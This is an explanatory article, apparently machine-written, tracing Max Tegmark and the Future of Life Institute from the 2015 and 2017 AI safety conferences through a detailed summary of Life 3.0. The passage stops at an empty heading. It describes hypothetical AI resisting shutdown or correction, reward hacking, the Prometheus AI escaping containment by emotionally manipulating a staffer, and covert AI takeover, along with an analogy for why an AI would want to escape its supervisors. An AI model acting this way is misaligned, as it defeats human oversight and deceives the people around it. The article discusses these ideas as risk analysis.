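# Max Tegmark's move from mapping AI futures in Life 3.0 to campaigning against superintelligence

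## Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute and the idea of superintelligence

Max Tegmark (born in Stockholm in 1967) is a Swedish-American physicist, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2017 he published *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI and leaves the reader to choose among them. In 2023 he began campaigning for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development, and since 2025 he has called for a halt with no end date. Before that, in FLI's first years, Tegmark and his colleagues worked alongside the people building AI and wanted them to do safety research and agree on some rules of conduct.

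### A cosmologist turns to AI

Tegmark took degrees in economics and engineering physics in Stockholm and a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, and joined MIT in 2004 after some years at the University of Pennsylvania. His scientific reputation rests on cosmology. He developed statistical methods for analyzing the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and for measuring the universe from maps of galaxies. Outside the field, people know him better for the mathematical universe hypothesis, his proposal that physical reality is itself a mathematical structure. *Max Tegmark*, his MIT faculty profile, describes a first quarter-century of research mostly on cosmology and quantum information, and a present focus on the physics of intelligence, which means using methods from physics to understand brains and AI systems. He also had some experience of campaigning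 from high school, when he volunteered for a Swedish peace society that worked for nuclear disarmament.

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Aguirre and Tegmark had already founded the Foundational Questions Institute together, and Aguirre also helped create the forecasting site Metaculus, according to FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* profile. Tegmark was FLI's president in the early years. FLI's *Our people* page now lists him as founder and chair, with Aguirre as president and chief executive, and all five founders sit on the board. Aguirre's statements as president therefore represent the institute but not necessarily Tegmark's own views.

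### I. J. Good's argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The usual reason for expecting superintelligence to follow soon after AGI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

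Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and they still use "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise it might produce. Good concluded that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

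"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises establish that each machine can improve on its predecessor, but not by how much or how quickly. If every generation is 10 per cent more able than the one before, ability doubles roughly every seven generations and grows without limit. If each gain is instead half the size of the previous one, the gains add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, so ability levels off rather than exploding. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the next improvement gets harder to find, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not specify.

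Tegmark acknowledged doubts about an intelligence explosion in an article first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes a 2008–09 panel of the AAAI, the field's main professional society, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel still wanted more research on the idea, beginning with a better definition. The article took no position on whether an explosion would happen.

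Good (1965) opened the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the paper was not a call for restraint. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. This is in tension with his condition about docility, since it is hard to plan how to control a machine whose design nobody can foresee.

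Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems they have built. Russell and colleagues explained how this could happen without any malice in the machine. People may specify the wrong goal. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible does best by that measure if it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. With a vacuum cleaner, someone notices and rewrites the instruction. But a very capable system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would interrupt the task, including a shutdown or a rewritten goal. It may also gather information, resources and freedom of action, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist correction. In 2015 Russell and colleagues thought that work on corrigible systems looked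 tractable.

### Puerto Rico, 2015: a conference, a letter and a research fund

FLI's first large project was a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, which brought together people who worried about these problems and people who were building the systems. According to FLI's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media, nobody could share anyone's remarks without permission, and the afternoons were free for breakout sessions on the beach. The scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as well as Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. One of the five main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence. Its speakers were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Other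 sessions dealt with jobs, law and the route to human-level AI.

The open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Its signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and that its potential benefits were huge, and they recommended more research, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't contain the word "superintelligence" or propose any limit on what anyone may build. FLI has since counted more than 11,000 signatures. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed, as did Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Nvidia's chief executive Jen-Hsun Huang. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The list could be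 this broad because signing committed companies to nothing, and researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still agree with every line.

Russell and colleagues made the longer case in the article on which the letter was based. Most of it covered near-term matters such as unemployment, self-driving cars and software that engineers can prove correct. On long-term problems, they noted that expert forecasts of human-level AI varied widely, but that few people would confidently call the chance of it negligible. They added that confident dismissals have a poor record, citing Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible chance of success in AI is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

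That argument justifies modest precautions. A demand as drastic as halting development needs either a much higher estimate of the danger or some reason to think that safety research will not be ready in time. In 2015 there seemed to be time. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Since the safety work might take decades, it was prudent to start at once. Russell and colleagues also said that some people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a label they vigorously rejected.

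Within days, on 15 January, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He said he did so because leading AI researchers had said in the letter that safety mattered, and he agreed with them. Tegmark's comment on the gift began "I love technology, because it's what's made 2015 better than the stone age". By the end of March, as Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results*, about 300 applicants had asked for some $100 million in all. On 1 July FLI chose 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight, and planned to award them about $7 million, including $1.2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

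The projects varied. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists three on systems that learn what people want by watching them, one on explaining an AI system's decisions to humans, one on keeping weapons under meaningful human control, and one, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. In the announcement, Tegmark distanced FLI from films about killer robots, which he thought distracted from the real issues.

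In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015) that summer, Tegmark described the problem as a race between the growing power of the technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. People can help wisdom win by speeding it up or by slowing the technology down, and all of the 2015 money went into speeding up the wisdom. Tallinn's favourite comparison also left out slowing down. He said that building advanced AI is like launching a rocket, where the builders first maximise acceleration and then need to think about steering.

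### Asilomar, 2017: twenty-three principles

FLI held a similar conference two years later at Asilomar in California, with a larger and more powerful guest list. A workshop for the grant recipients came first, and one of its panels debated whether recursive self-improvement would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) records the main conference, held from 5 to 8 January. Hassabis, LeCun and Musk spoke there, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI (Amodei now leads its rival Anthropic). Musk and Hassabis also joined a panel on superintelligence whose title included the question "What would we like to happen?" Tegmark built his book, published later that year, around much the same question.

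This time the organisers wanted a set of principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they arrived at them. They condensed existing reports on AI's risks and opportunities into a draft list, then revised it after surveying the attendees before the meeting. At the meeting, small groups rewrote individual principles and in several cases produced competing versions. A final survey then measured support for every version. The 23 principles that made the list each had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

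With a threshold that high, about one attendee in nine could block a proposal, and many attendees worked for the companies whose conduct was at issue. A ban on superintelligence seems very unlikely to have passed, whoever proposed it. The Principles are therefore good evidence of what a selected group of researchers and executives would accept in January 2017, but weak evidence of what Tegmark himself thought.

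Two of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern races. Under principle 5, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under principle 18, nations should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Neither principle is against a race to AGI in itself. Principle 5 is based on the assumption that several teams will be building AI at once, and it covers only how carefully they do it.

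Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement. Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals, and only if it benefits all of humanity "rather than one state or organization". Both principles set conditions on building, so anyone who signed could continue working towards superintelligence. The text doesn't define which measures count as strict or who decides whether an ideal is widely shared. Taken literally, principle 23 rules out a superintelligence that a single company builds for its own profit or a single government builds for its own advantage, but it came with no inspections or penalties.

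Some of the people who signed had reservations about the long-term principles. Under principle 19, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed, as any scientist would, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman general AI was coming very soon. He thought this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists misusing existing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He said AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because they lose little if they are wrong. That loss depends on the cost of the planning, which in 2017 was still a few million dollars of research.

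Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, thought the Principles required too little transparency. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the two transparency clauses cover only AI that causes harm and AI that takes part in judicial decisions, although principles 19 and 20 allow for systems that could transform life on Earth.

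The Future of Life Institute has collected 5,720 signatures for the Principles. Tegmark and the institute set out their later positions in four main documents:

- August 2017: *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's own book on possible futures with advanced AI.
- March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from FLI whose signatories call on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
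- October 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from FLI, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.
- March 2026: the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which a coalition that FLI organised demands that AI serve people and not replace them.

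## Life 3.0: twelve futures and a question put to the reader

Tegmark wrote the epilogue to his second book, *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), on 9 January 2017, while flying home from the Asilomar conference. He wrote the book for people outside the field. He had left the Puerto Rico meeting two years earlier thinking that the discussion there was the most important conversation of the time, and that AI researchers should not have it only among themselves, because it concerned everyone's future. So he spends most of the book describing what might happen and asking readers what they want to happen.

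### Three stages of life

Tegmark defines life very broadly, as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate, so a machine could count as alive. He then sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. His first category, Life 1.0, can redesign neither its body, which he calls hardware, nor its behaviour, which he calls software. Bacteria belong here. Many of them find sugar by reversing their flagella to change direction whenever the concentration is lower than it was a couple of seconds ago. A bacterium can't learn a better rule, because its DNA fixes both its behaviour and its body, and only evolution over many generations alters either.

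Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still builds the body, but people acquire most of their software after birth, by learning languages, trades and beliefs. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes of information and their DNA about one gigabyte, so no baby could be born with an adult's skills. Life 3.0 would design its own hardware as well as its software. It doesn't exist yet, although Tegmark allows that people with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as Life 2.1.

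The scheme is simple and a little loaded, because it makes advanced AI look like the next step in a history that began with the first cells. Tegmark writes that life needs this "final upgrade" before it can spread through the cosmos and flourish for billions of years. A reader who accepts that will see never building such machines as an enormous loss, however dangerous it is to build them.

Tegmark also sorts people by when they expect human-level AI and whether they expect it to be good. Digital utopians think it will come this century and almost certainly turn out well. Tegmark's main example is Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued with Elon Musk about it late into the night at a party in 2015 and accused him of being "specieist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon. Techno-skeptics think human-level AI is too far away to worry about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark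 he was 100 per cent sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime, and repeated the figure when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, such as Stuart Russell and Tegmark himself, think the outcome is uncertain and safety research improves the odds.

Tegmark asks readers to take all three of these schools seriously. His diagram also has a corner for "Luddites", who are convinced that the outcome will be bad and oppose AI. He gives them no spokesman and no section of their own, so the debate he described in 2017 did not include outright opposition to the technology.

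### The tale of the Omega Team

The book opens with a short story about the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company. The team has almost built general AI, though their colleagues regard them as likeable dreamers who are decades away from it. They know their plan is extremely dangerous, but they go ahead because they are convinced that someone less idealistic will otherwise build it first. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

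Their AI, Prometheus, is still far worse than people at many things. The Omegas have concentrated only on making it good at programming AI systems, because they believe I. J. Good's argument and expect a machine that is good at AI design to teach itself everything else. They switch it on at nine on a Friday morning, and by ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded their targets, and that night they set the tenth version to earning money.

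Prometheus starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing recordings. It can do about half the kinds of job offered there. The Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rented computers, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. They cap their earnings at about a million dollars a day because earning more would draw attention.

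Meanwhile the Omegas try to keep Prometheus locked in. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to a computer they control. Programs it writes for outside jobs run inside a simulated computer with one input and one output, and the Omegas wipe its memory after every task. These precautions cost them a fortune. Video games would have been the obvious next product, but a game needs full access to the player's machine, and the Omegas can't be sure what else a program written by Prometheus might do there.

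The Omegas choose films instead, because people can watch them without running any of Prometheus's code. Prometheus finishes its first animated feature by Sunday night. The Omegas launch a streaming service the following Friday, and it earns $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day within three. They hire real screenwriters as cover, invent suppliers in remote towns, and build data centres through shell companies whose staff don't know what the machines are computing.

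The Omegas turn next to technology. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas pass them to engineers around the world, who believe that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years the group has far better computers than anyone else, and keeps them for Prometheus. The public sees a sudden boom in batteries, solar panels and cancer drugs from companies with no visible connection to one another. Robots take over most work in farming, factories, transport and shops. The companies become popular by spending some of their profits on community projects that employ the people they have put out of work.

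The Omegas gain political power through free news channels, which carry no advertising and employ excellent journalists. At first they use the channels only to earn people's trust. About two years after switching Prometheus on, they start using them to play down old conflicts and promote a programme of seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and smaller armies. Most of the seven weaken national governments. The programme wins votes partly because the poorest half of the world had been earning only about 4 per cent of global income, so a modest share of the profits transforms their lives and earns their gratitude. Parties that back the slogans win election after election. An alliance of companies takes over schools, health care and roads, and its budget outgrows those of all governments combined. Coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who hold out. A single group now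 runs the planet, and Tegmark ends by asking what its plan is.

Most people in the story end up better off, but they have lost control of their political future without noticing, through elections they thought were free. Tegmark leaves readers to decide whether this outcome bothers them.

### Why Tegmark told it

Tegmark returns to the story in his fourth chapter, where he breaks a takeover into three steps: someone builds AGI, uses it to make superintelligence, and then uses or unleashes the superintelligence to seize power. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen the way it does with the Omegas. He thinks the fastest and most dramatic cases deserve attention because nobody can show that they are extremely unlikely, and people need to understand them in time to take precautions. He tells readers to treat the plots skeptically, since they mainly show that "we're pretty clueless about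 what will and won't happen".

Small changes make the story much darker, despite the Omegas' good intentions. The chief executive might have secretly had the ambitions of a Stalin. He could have made everyone wear a "security bracelet" that uploads their conversations, reports their position and injects poison if they try to remove it. Armed agents might have raided the building and taken Prometheus for their own government or a foreign one.

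Tegmark also thinks it "highly likely" that Prometheus would escape, given the flaws in the Omegas' security. To explain why it would want to, he asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except them, and that a group of kindergartners has locked them in a cell and told them to help humanity flourish. The children can't read, won't hand over any tools and veto every suggestion that might lead to an escape. A prisoner who sincerely wanted to help these children would still try to get out, because the work would go much faster. In the same way, an AI with a good goal has a reason to free itself from slower and less capable supervisors. In one version, Prometheus escapes by imitating the dead wife of Steve, a junior team member who is alone on the night shift. It bases the imitation on her videos and writings and fills the gaps by watching his reactions.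 Adding one forgotten rule would not solve the Omegas' problem, because a system much cleverer than its guards can probably think of something they haven't.

### How fast, and how many

Tegmark says the whole story depends on speed and the absence of rivals. If progress took decades, other companies would catch up and competition would push the price of Prometheus's work down to almost nothing, so the Omegas would never get rich enough to take over.

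Tegmark borrows Nick Bostrom's analysis of how fast an AI could improve itself. Like Good's argument, it depends on whether improvements get harder to find, which is uncertain. If they don't, an AI that does most of the work on itself keeps doubling its ability at regular intervals, and the length of the interval determines whether people see an explosion or a long, gradual rise. New software can take minutes and new hardware can take years, so an AI that can improve a great deal through software alone would advance much faster.

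Cost also limits self-improvement, which will accelerate only when the machine costs well below a programmer's wage to run. If the first human-level AI needed a million dollars' worth of computing for each hour of human-level work, nobody would use it to improve itself, because human programmers would be far cheaper.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Tegmark had given far too little support for the fast version. He titled his 2017 review *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, "foom" being slang for an AI that very suddenly improves itself. Hanson pointed out that the book contains little about hardware, although Tegmark says his subject is life that redesigns its hardware. The book's core is a single AI that quickly rewrites its own software and outpaces everyone else.

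Hanson doubted that picture for several reasons. Prometheus first becomes intelligent in some general way and then picks up particular skills with little data and modest hardware. People learn specific skills first and are notoriously bad at transferring them, so students struggle with an exam question slightly different from the one in the lecture. Technologies have mostly improved gradually, and the leading team has usually had only a modest lead. The nearest historical parallel Hanson could find was when early humans became able to talk, reason and copy one another, and even they needed roughly a million years to take over the planet. He expected a 350-page book to argue in detail that AI would be so different, but found only Tegmark's suspicion that there is an undiscovered simple design for a powerful mind, a few remarks about the instability of a world with several AIs, and an appeal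 to humility.

Tegmark can reply that he never said a fast takeoff was likely. He reports that well-known researchers disagree and concludes that nobody knows. That uncertainty is enough to justify the modest spending on safety research he was asking for at the time, but not anything expensive, and Hanson is right that the book has little to offer on the probability of a fast takeoff. Hanson's objection is weaker against the surveillance state scenario. Most of the spying Tegmark describes needs only the data that phones, cameras and banks were already collecting in 2017, plus software to read it all, and a government could build that up slowly.

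### Twelve aftermaths

In his fifth chapter, Tegmark describes twelve "aftermath scenarios" for what the world might look like once the race to AGI is over. They include cyborgs, who are people with machine parts, and uploads, which are human minds running as software.

| Scenario | Is there a superintelligence? | Who is in control? | What becomes of humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Yes, many | Property owners, chiefly the AIs | They live alongside AIs, cyborgs and uploads |
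| Benevolent Dictator | Yes, one | The AI, openly | They live in comfort under strict rules |
| Protector God | Yes, one | The AI, in secret | They thrive and feel in charge |
| Zookeeper | Yes, one | The AI | Some survive, like animals in a zoo |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Humans, but the AI blocks any rival AI | They carry on, for better or worse |
| Enslaved God | Yes, one | Whoever controls the AI | It depends on the controllers |
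| Conquerors | Yes, one or more | The AIs | The AIs kill them all |
| Descendants | Yes, many | The AIs | They die out contentedly |
| Egalitarian Utopia | No | Humans | They share wealth and live with cyborgs and uploads |
| 1984 | No | A human bureaucracy | They live under total surveillance |
| Reversion | Not any longer | Humans | About 100 million live as medieval farmers |
| Self-Destruction | No | Nobody | They kill themselves off |

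Five of the eight futures with superintelligence have one AI at the centre, so Hanson's doubts about a single dominant system apply to much of this list as well. The only happy future with many superintelligences is the Libertarian Utopia, and Tegmark isn't sure it would last. In it, the AIs own most of the planet but respect everyone's property, and many humans live well by selling them a little land. But the AIs don't need people, and he sees no reason why they would keep respecting human property for thousands of years, or why the smartest of them wouldn't take over. Because property rights are the only rule, a vindictive person could also legally buy an uploaded copy of an enemy and torture it.

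The Egalitarian Utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, abolishes property instead. Robots make whatever people ask for, from free designs and recycled materials, and everyone has a basic income. Tegmark objects that the robots seem intelligent, yet nobody asks whether they are slaves. He also objects that the novel doesn't explain why no one has built a superintelligence, since someone eventually will if technology keeps improving.

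In Protector God, the AI hides from people and plants useful ideas in their minds while they sleep. Had it existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a stroke. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen, much as British codebreakers in the Second World War let some convoys sink so that Germany would not guess they had broken its codes. The less kind Zookeeper AI keeps some humans for the reason people keep pandas, and Tegmark notes that zoos are designed for the visitors' pleasure.

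Humans disappear in both Conquerors and Descendants. Conquering AIs might regard people as a threat or a nuisance, or might need their atoms for something else. Tegmark compares humans facing such AIs to elephants 100,000 years ago, wondering why creatures as small as humans would ever want to kill them. In Descendants, every person raises a charming robot child who shares their values, and the last generations die happy. Tegmark notes that the two futures might not differ at all over the following billions of years, since the robot children could be pretending. Hanson replied that his own children had never proved they weren't pretending either.

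### Benevolent Dictator, Enslaved God and Gatekeeper

Under the Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs the world and everyone knows it. Its builders gave it a much subtler goal than maximising the happiness that people report, which might have led it to put everyone on a morphine drip. It has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors, including ones for learning, art, parties, wildlife, games and each of the religions. People may move between them. A few rules hold everywhere, such as bans on hurting others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality, the AI lets them choose between prison and leaving for good. Everyone wears the security bracelet from the darker version of the Omega story, which the AI can use to sedate or execute them.

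The AI does what its makers intended, and Tegmark thinks most people there would be content, but he still finds a good deal wrong with this future. Some people want more children than the AI permits. Others are appalled by what goes on in the next sector and want to stop it. Those who want humans to govern themselves keep quiet, because opposing the AI would be suicidal. Boredom is a deeper problem than any of these. Nobody has a reason to do science when the AI already has the answers, or to invent anything when it will supply whatever they ask for. People can climb rocks and rediscover old theorems, but everyone knows it is only entertainment.

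In the Enslaved God scenario, humans stay in charge by confining a superintelligence and using what it invents. The Omega story ends this way if Prometheus never gets out. Tegmark says some AI researchers seem to be aiming for this by default, and he quotes Tom Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who said in 2015 that "Machines are our slaves". Life in this scenario depends entirely on the people who control the superintelligence, who could abolish disease and crime or make everyone else worship them.

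If rival groups each have an enslaved AI, the arrangement may not last long. A group that thinks its AI is stronger has a reason to strike first, and a group that is behind has a reason to neglect security to catch up, which makes an escape more likely. Even with only one such AI, the more its owners fear an escape, the less of its technology they can use. To be safe, they must stick to inventions they understand and can build themselves.

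They must also govern well for a very long time. A single ruler is efficient but may become corrupt, and a committee may become bureaucratic. Leaders will fail to learn if they listen to nobody, but listening to outsiders may let the AI change their values. Tegmark says the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have lasted two thousand years, and critics accuse it of changing both too little and too much. He says anyone who likes this scenario should treat research on durable government as one of the most urgent tasks.

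If the AI is conscious, its owners may be keeping a mind in solitary confinement forever. They could try to build one without emotions, one that enjoys its work, or one with no consciousness at all. But if an unconscious AI escaped and killed everyone, nobody in the universe would be left to experience anything, which Tegmark calls arguably the worst outcome imaginable. The owners could also let the AI amuse itself in its own virtual world between jobs, but then it would want more computing power, which would give it another motive to break out.

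In the Gatekeeper scenario, people build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, while interfering as little as it can. Tegmark credits the idea to FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre in a footnote. The Gatekeeper first uses culture to spread the idea that humans should run their own affairs. If researchers try to build a superintelligence anyway, it discourages them, then distracts them, and as a last resort sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing the relevant memories. Humans decide everything else. They can have robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and something like the Egalitarian Utopia could last.

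Critics would say that the Gatekeeper holds humanity back permanently. If spreading beyond the Solar System takes superintelligence, people will never do it. And because the AI's only goal is to prevent rival AIs, it would do nothing to stop a famine, a war or human extinction. As with every friendly AI on the list, its builders would also have to give it the right goal and make sure that it kept that goal while it repeatedly redesigned itself. A group that could do this would already have solved most of the problem that made superintelligence frightening.

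### Futures without superintelligence

Tegmark also asks whether people who dislike these futures could simply stop, since things are "pretty nice" as they are. He answers with a scenario he calls 1984, in which a worldwide surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research and keeps the ban in force for thousands of years. No one person is in charge, and officials watch one another under rules that none of them can change. The state has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record. Some people still dream of a freer society, but those who survive learn to keep it to themselves.

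Tegmark makes the ban so grim because he thinks only a worldwide totalitarian government could make humanity give up technology on a broad scale. He notes that the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Eric Drexler had come to the same conclusion. If some countries give up a powerful technology and others don't, the others grow richer and stronger until they take over. The Chinese invented gunpowder but developed guns less aggressively than the Europeans did, and Britain defeated them in the First Opium War. A ban therefore has to cover everyone, and enforcing it requires watching everyone. Such surveillance is much easier now than it was in East Germany. A former Stasi officer told an interviewer that his department there could tap only forty phones at a time.

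The argument is weaker when applied to superintelligence alone, because Tegmark is talking about giving up technology broadly. In the same book he supports an international ban on autonomous weapons, a much narrower measure that he treats as a matter for treaties. The Opium War shows only that a country which keeps a useful weapon beats one that gives it up. A country that builds a superintelligence gains in that way only if it can control it, and one chapter earlier Tegmark had judged that the Omegas would probably lose control of theirs. He doesn't connect the two points, but together they imply that a government which expected to lose control would have no reason to break the ban. Tegmark later faced the objection that a ban needs mass surveillance when he called for a prohibition himself.

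The reversion scenario is worse than the 1984 one. After taking over the world, the Omegas decide to get rid of technology altogether. They release a plague engineered to kill everyone who knows anything about science, and blame it on terrorists. Robots demolish the cities and teach the survivors to farm with early medieval tools. Then the robots dismantle one another, and a nuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus. This atrocity holds technology back for a little over a thousand years. People will probably rediscover it, and if they don't, they can do nothing about the next large asteroid, or about the Sun, which will boil away the oceans in about a billion years.

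The Self-Destruction scenario doesn't require AI. Tegmark's main example is accidental nuclear war, which he thinks probably has a yearly chance higher than one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of going 10,000 years without such a war is about 0.005 per cent. Most scientists guess that some people would survive it, but Tegmark also describes weapons that might kill everyone, such as bombs wrapped in cobalt to poison the whole planet. He also imagines two superpowers that each build billions of tiny drones to kill anyone who isn't wearing the right identity tag. If war breaks out, everyone dies, because nobody wears both tags. Tegmark's point is that such disasters could happen even though no sane leader wants them.

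Together with the Gatekeeper, these futures make stopping look like a poor choice. In each future where superintelligence is blocked, people lose their freedom, their technology or their chance of reaching the stars. The list has no future in which democracies agree on a limit, inspect one another's data centres and otherwise go on as before. It comes closest in the Libertarian Utopia, where people in the human-only zones have banned machines as intelligent as themselves and live quite happily, though only because the AIs outside let them. The omission is a large one, even though Tegmark warns that his list is incomplete and may have left the option out because hardly anyone was proposing it.

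In one passage of the book, quoted by Hanson, Tegmark does set a condition, writing that two problems, how to align an AI's goals and whose goals to choose, "need to be solved before any superintelligence is developed". Read strictly, that means nobody may build one until both problems are solved, but Tegmark instead concludes that philosophers and engineers should hurry.

### The question to the reader

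Tegmark refuses to predict what will happen if humanity builds human-level AI. He writes that "we have no idea," and that he knows at least one respected researcher who takes each of his takeover stories seriously. The only dates he offers come from polls at FLI conferences. The median guess for human-level AI was 2055 in Puerto Rico and 2047 at Asilomar two years later, although some people in Puerto Rico guessed hundreds of years. The two groups were different, so some of that shift may reflect who attended. With both dates at least thirty years away, it was reasonable to begin by asking the public what it wanted.

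Tegmark calls it a mistake to ask passively what will happen. That would be the right question if a superior alien civilisation were on its way to Earth, because people could do nothing about it. But an AI civilisation would exist only because people had built it, so they should ask what future they want. He therefore begins Chapter 5 with seven questions and advises readers to write down their answers before going on. The first is whether they want superintelligence to exist at all. Others concern who should be in control, whether AIs should be conscious and whether life should spread into space. At the end of the chapter, he asks readers which scenarios appeal to them, which ones people should try hard to avoid, and whether they have a clear favourite. He had tried the list of scenarios on friends and colleagues and found no consensus. Even people who liked a scenario tended to find something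 in it that bothered them.

The Future of Life Institute took the question to the public. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised each of the twelve futures in a line or two on the institute's website and invited visitors to give their views. The institute's *superintelligence survey* asked, among other things, what a future civilisation should strive for, and displayed a running count of people's preferred scenarios. Respondents were self-selected, and many had presumably come to the site because of the book, so the count could describe Tegmark's audience but not the public at large. A reader who picks the Protector God also has no means of bringing it about, and a company building AI can proceed without knowing what the reader picked.

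Tegmark cares most about consciousness, because without it nothing in the universe could be good or beautiful to anyone. His first goal for the future is to keep it in existence, in biological or artificial form. Human control matters less by that standard. He told the Guardian in 2017 that machines taking control need not be a bad thing, and an AI is in charge in two of the book's more attractive futures, Benevolent Dictator and Protector God. In both, though, the AI's goal is for people to flourish, and he thought nobody yet knew how to guarantee that an AI would have that goal.

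In the epilogue, Tegmark recalls crying in a tunnel near the Science Museum in London in 2014, after an exhibition on machines and minds had made him wonder whether humans were making themselves obsolete. Three years later he writes that he feels "more optimistic about the future of life than I have in a long time". Almost everyone he had mentioned in the book had just spent several days together at Asilomar, and he was astonished by how much they agreed on, even though some of his favourites had been dropped from the Principles under the 90 per cent rule. Researchers were publishing on AI safety and holding workshops at mainstream conferences. Large companies had set up a partnership for beneficial AI, and Musk and others had promised a billion dollars to OpenAI, a new non-profit company.

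Tegmark also describes a phone call, a week before the Puerto Rico conference, in which Musk nearly backed out of paying for the safety research. Musk feared that the research would give people a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would pay lip service to safety and carry on. Tegmark persuaded him by explaining how much good it would do to make the subject respectable.

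## Why Tegmark says he moved from discussion to campaigning

Safety research became respectable, as Tegmark had told Musk it would. But by 2022 he thought that AI policy had mostly gone backwards since he finished *Life 3.0*, and in spring 2023 he was asking laboratories to stop their largest training runs. His explanations for this change are broadly consistent with one another, though not always with what he had said earlier.

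### The 2018 TED talk

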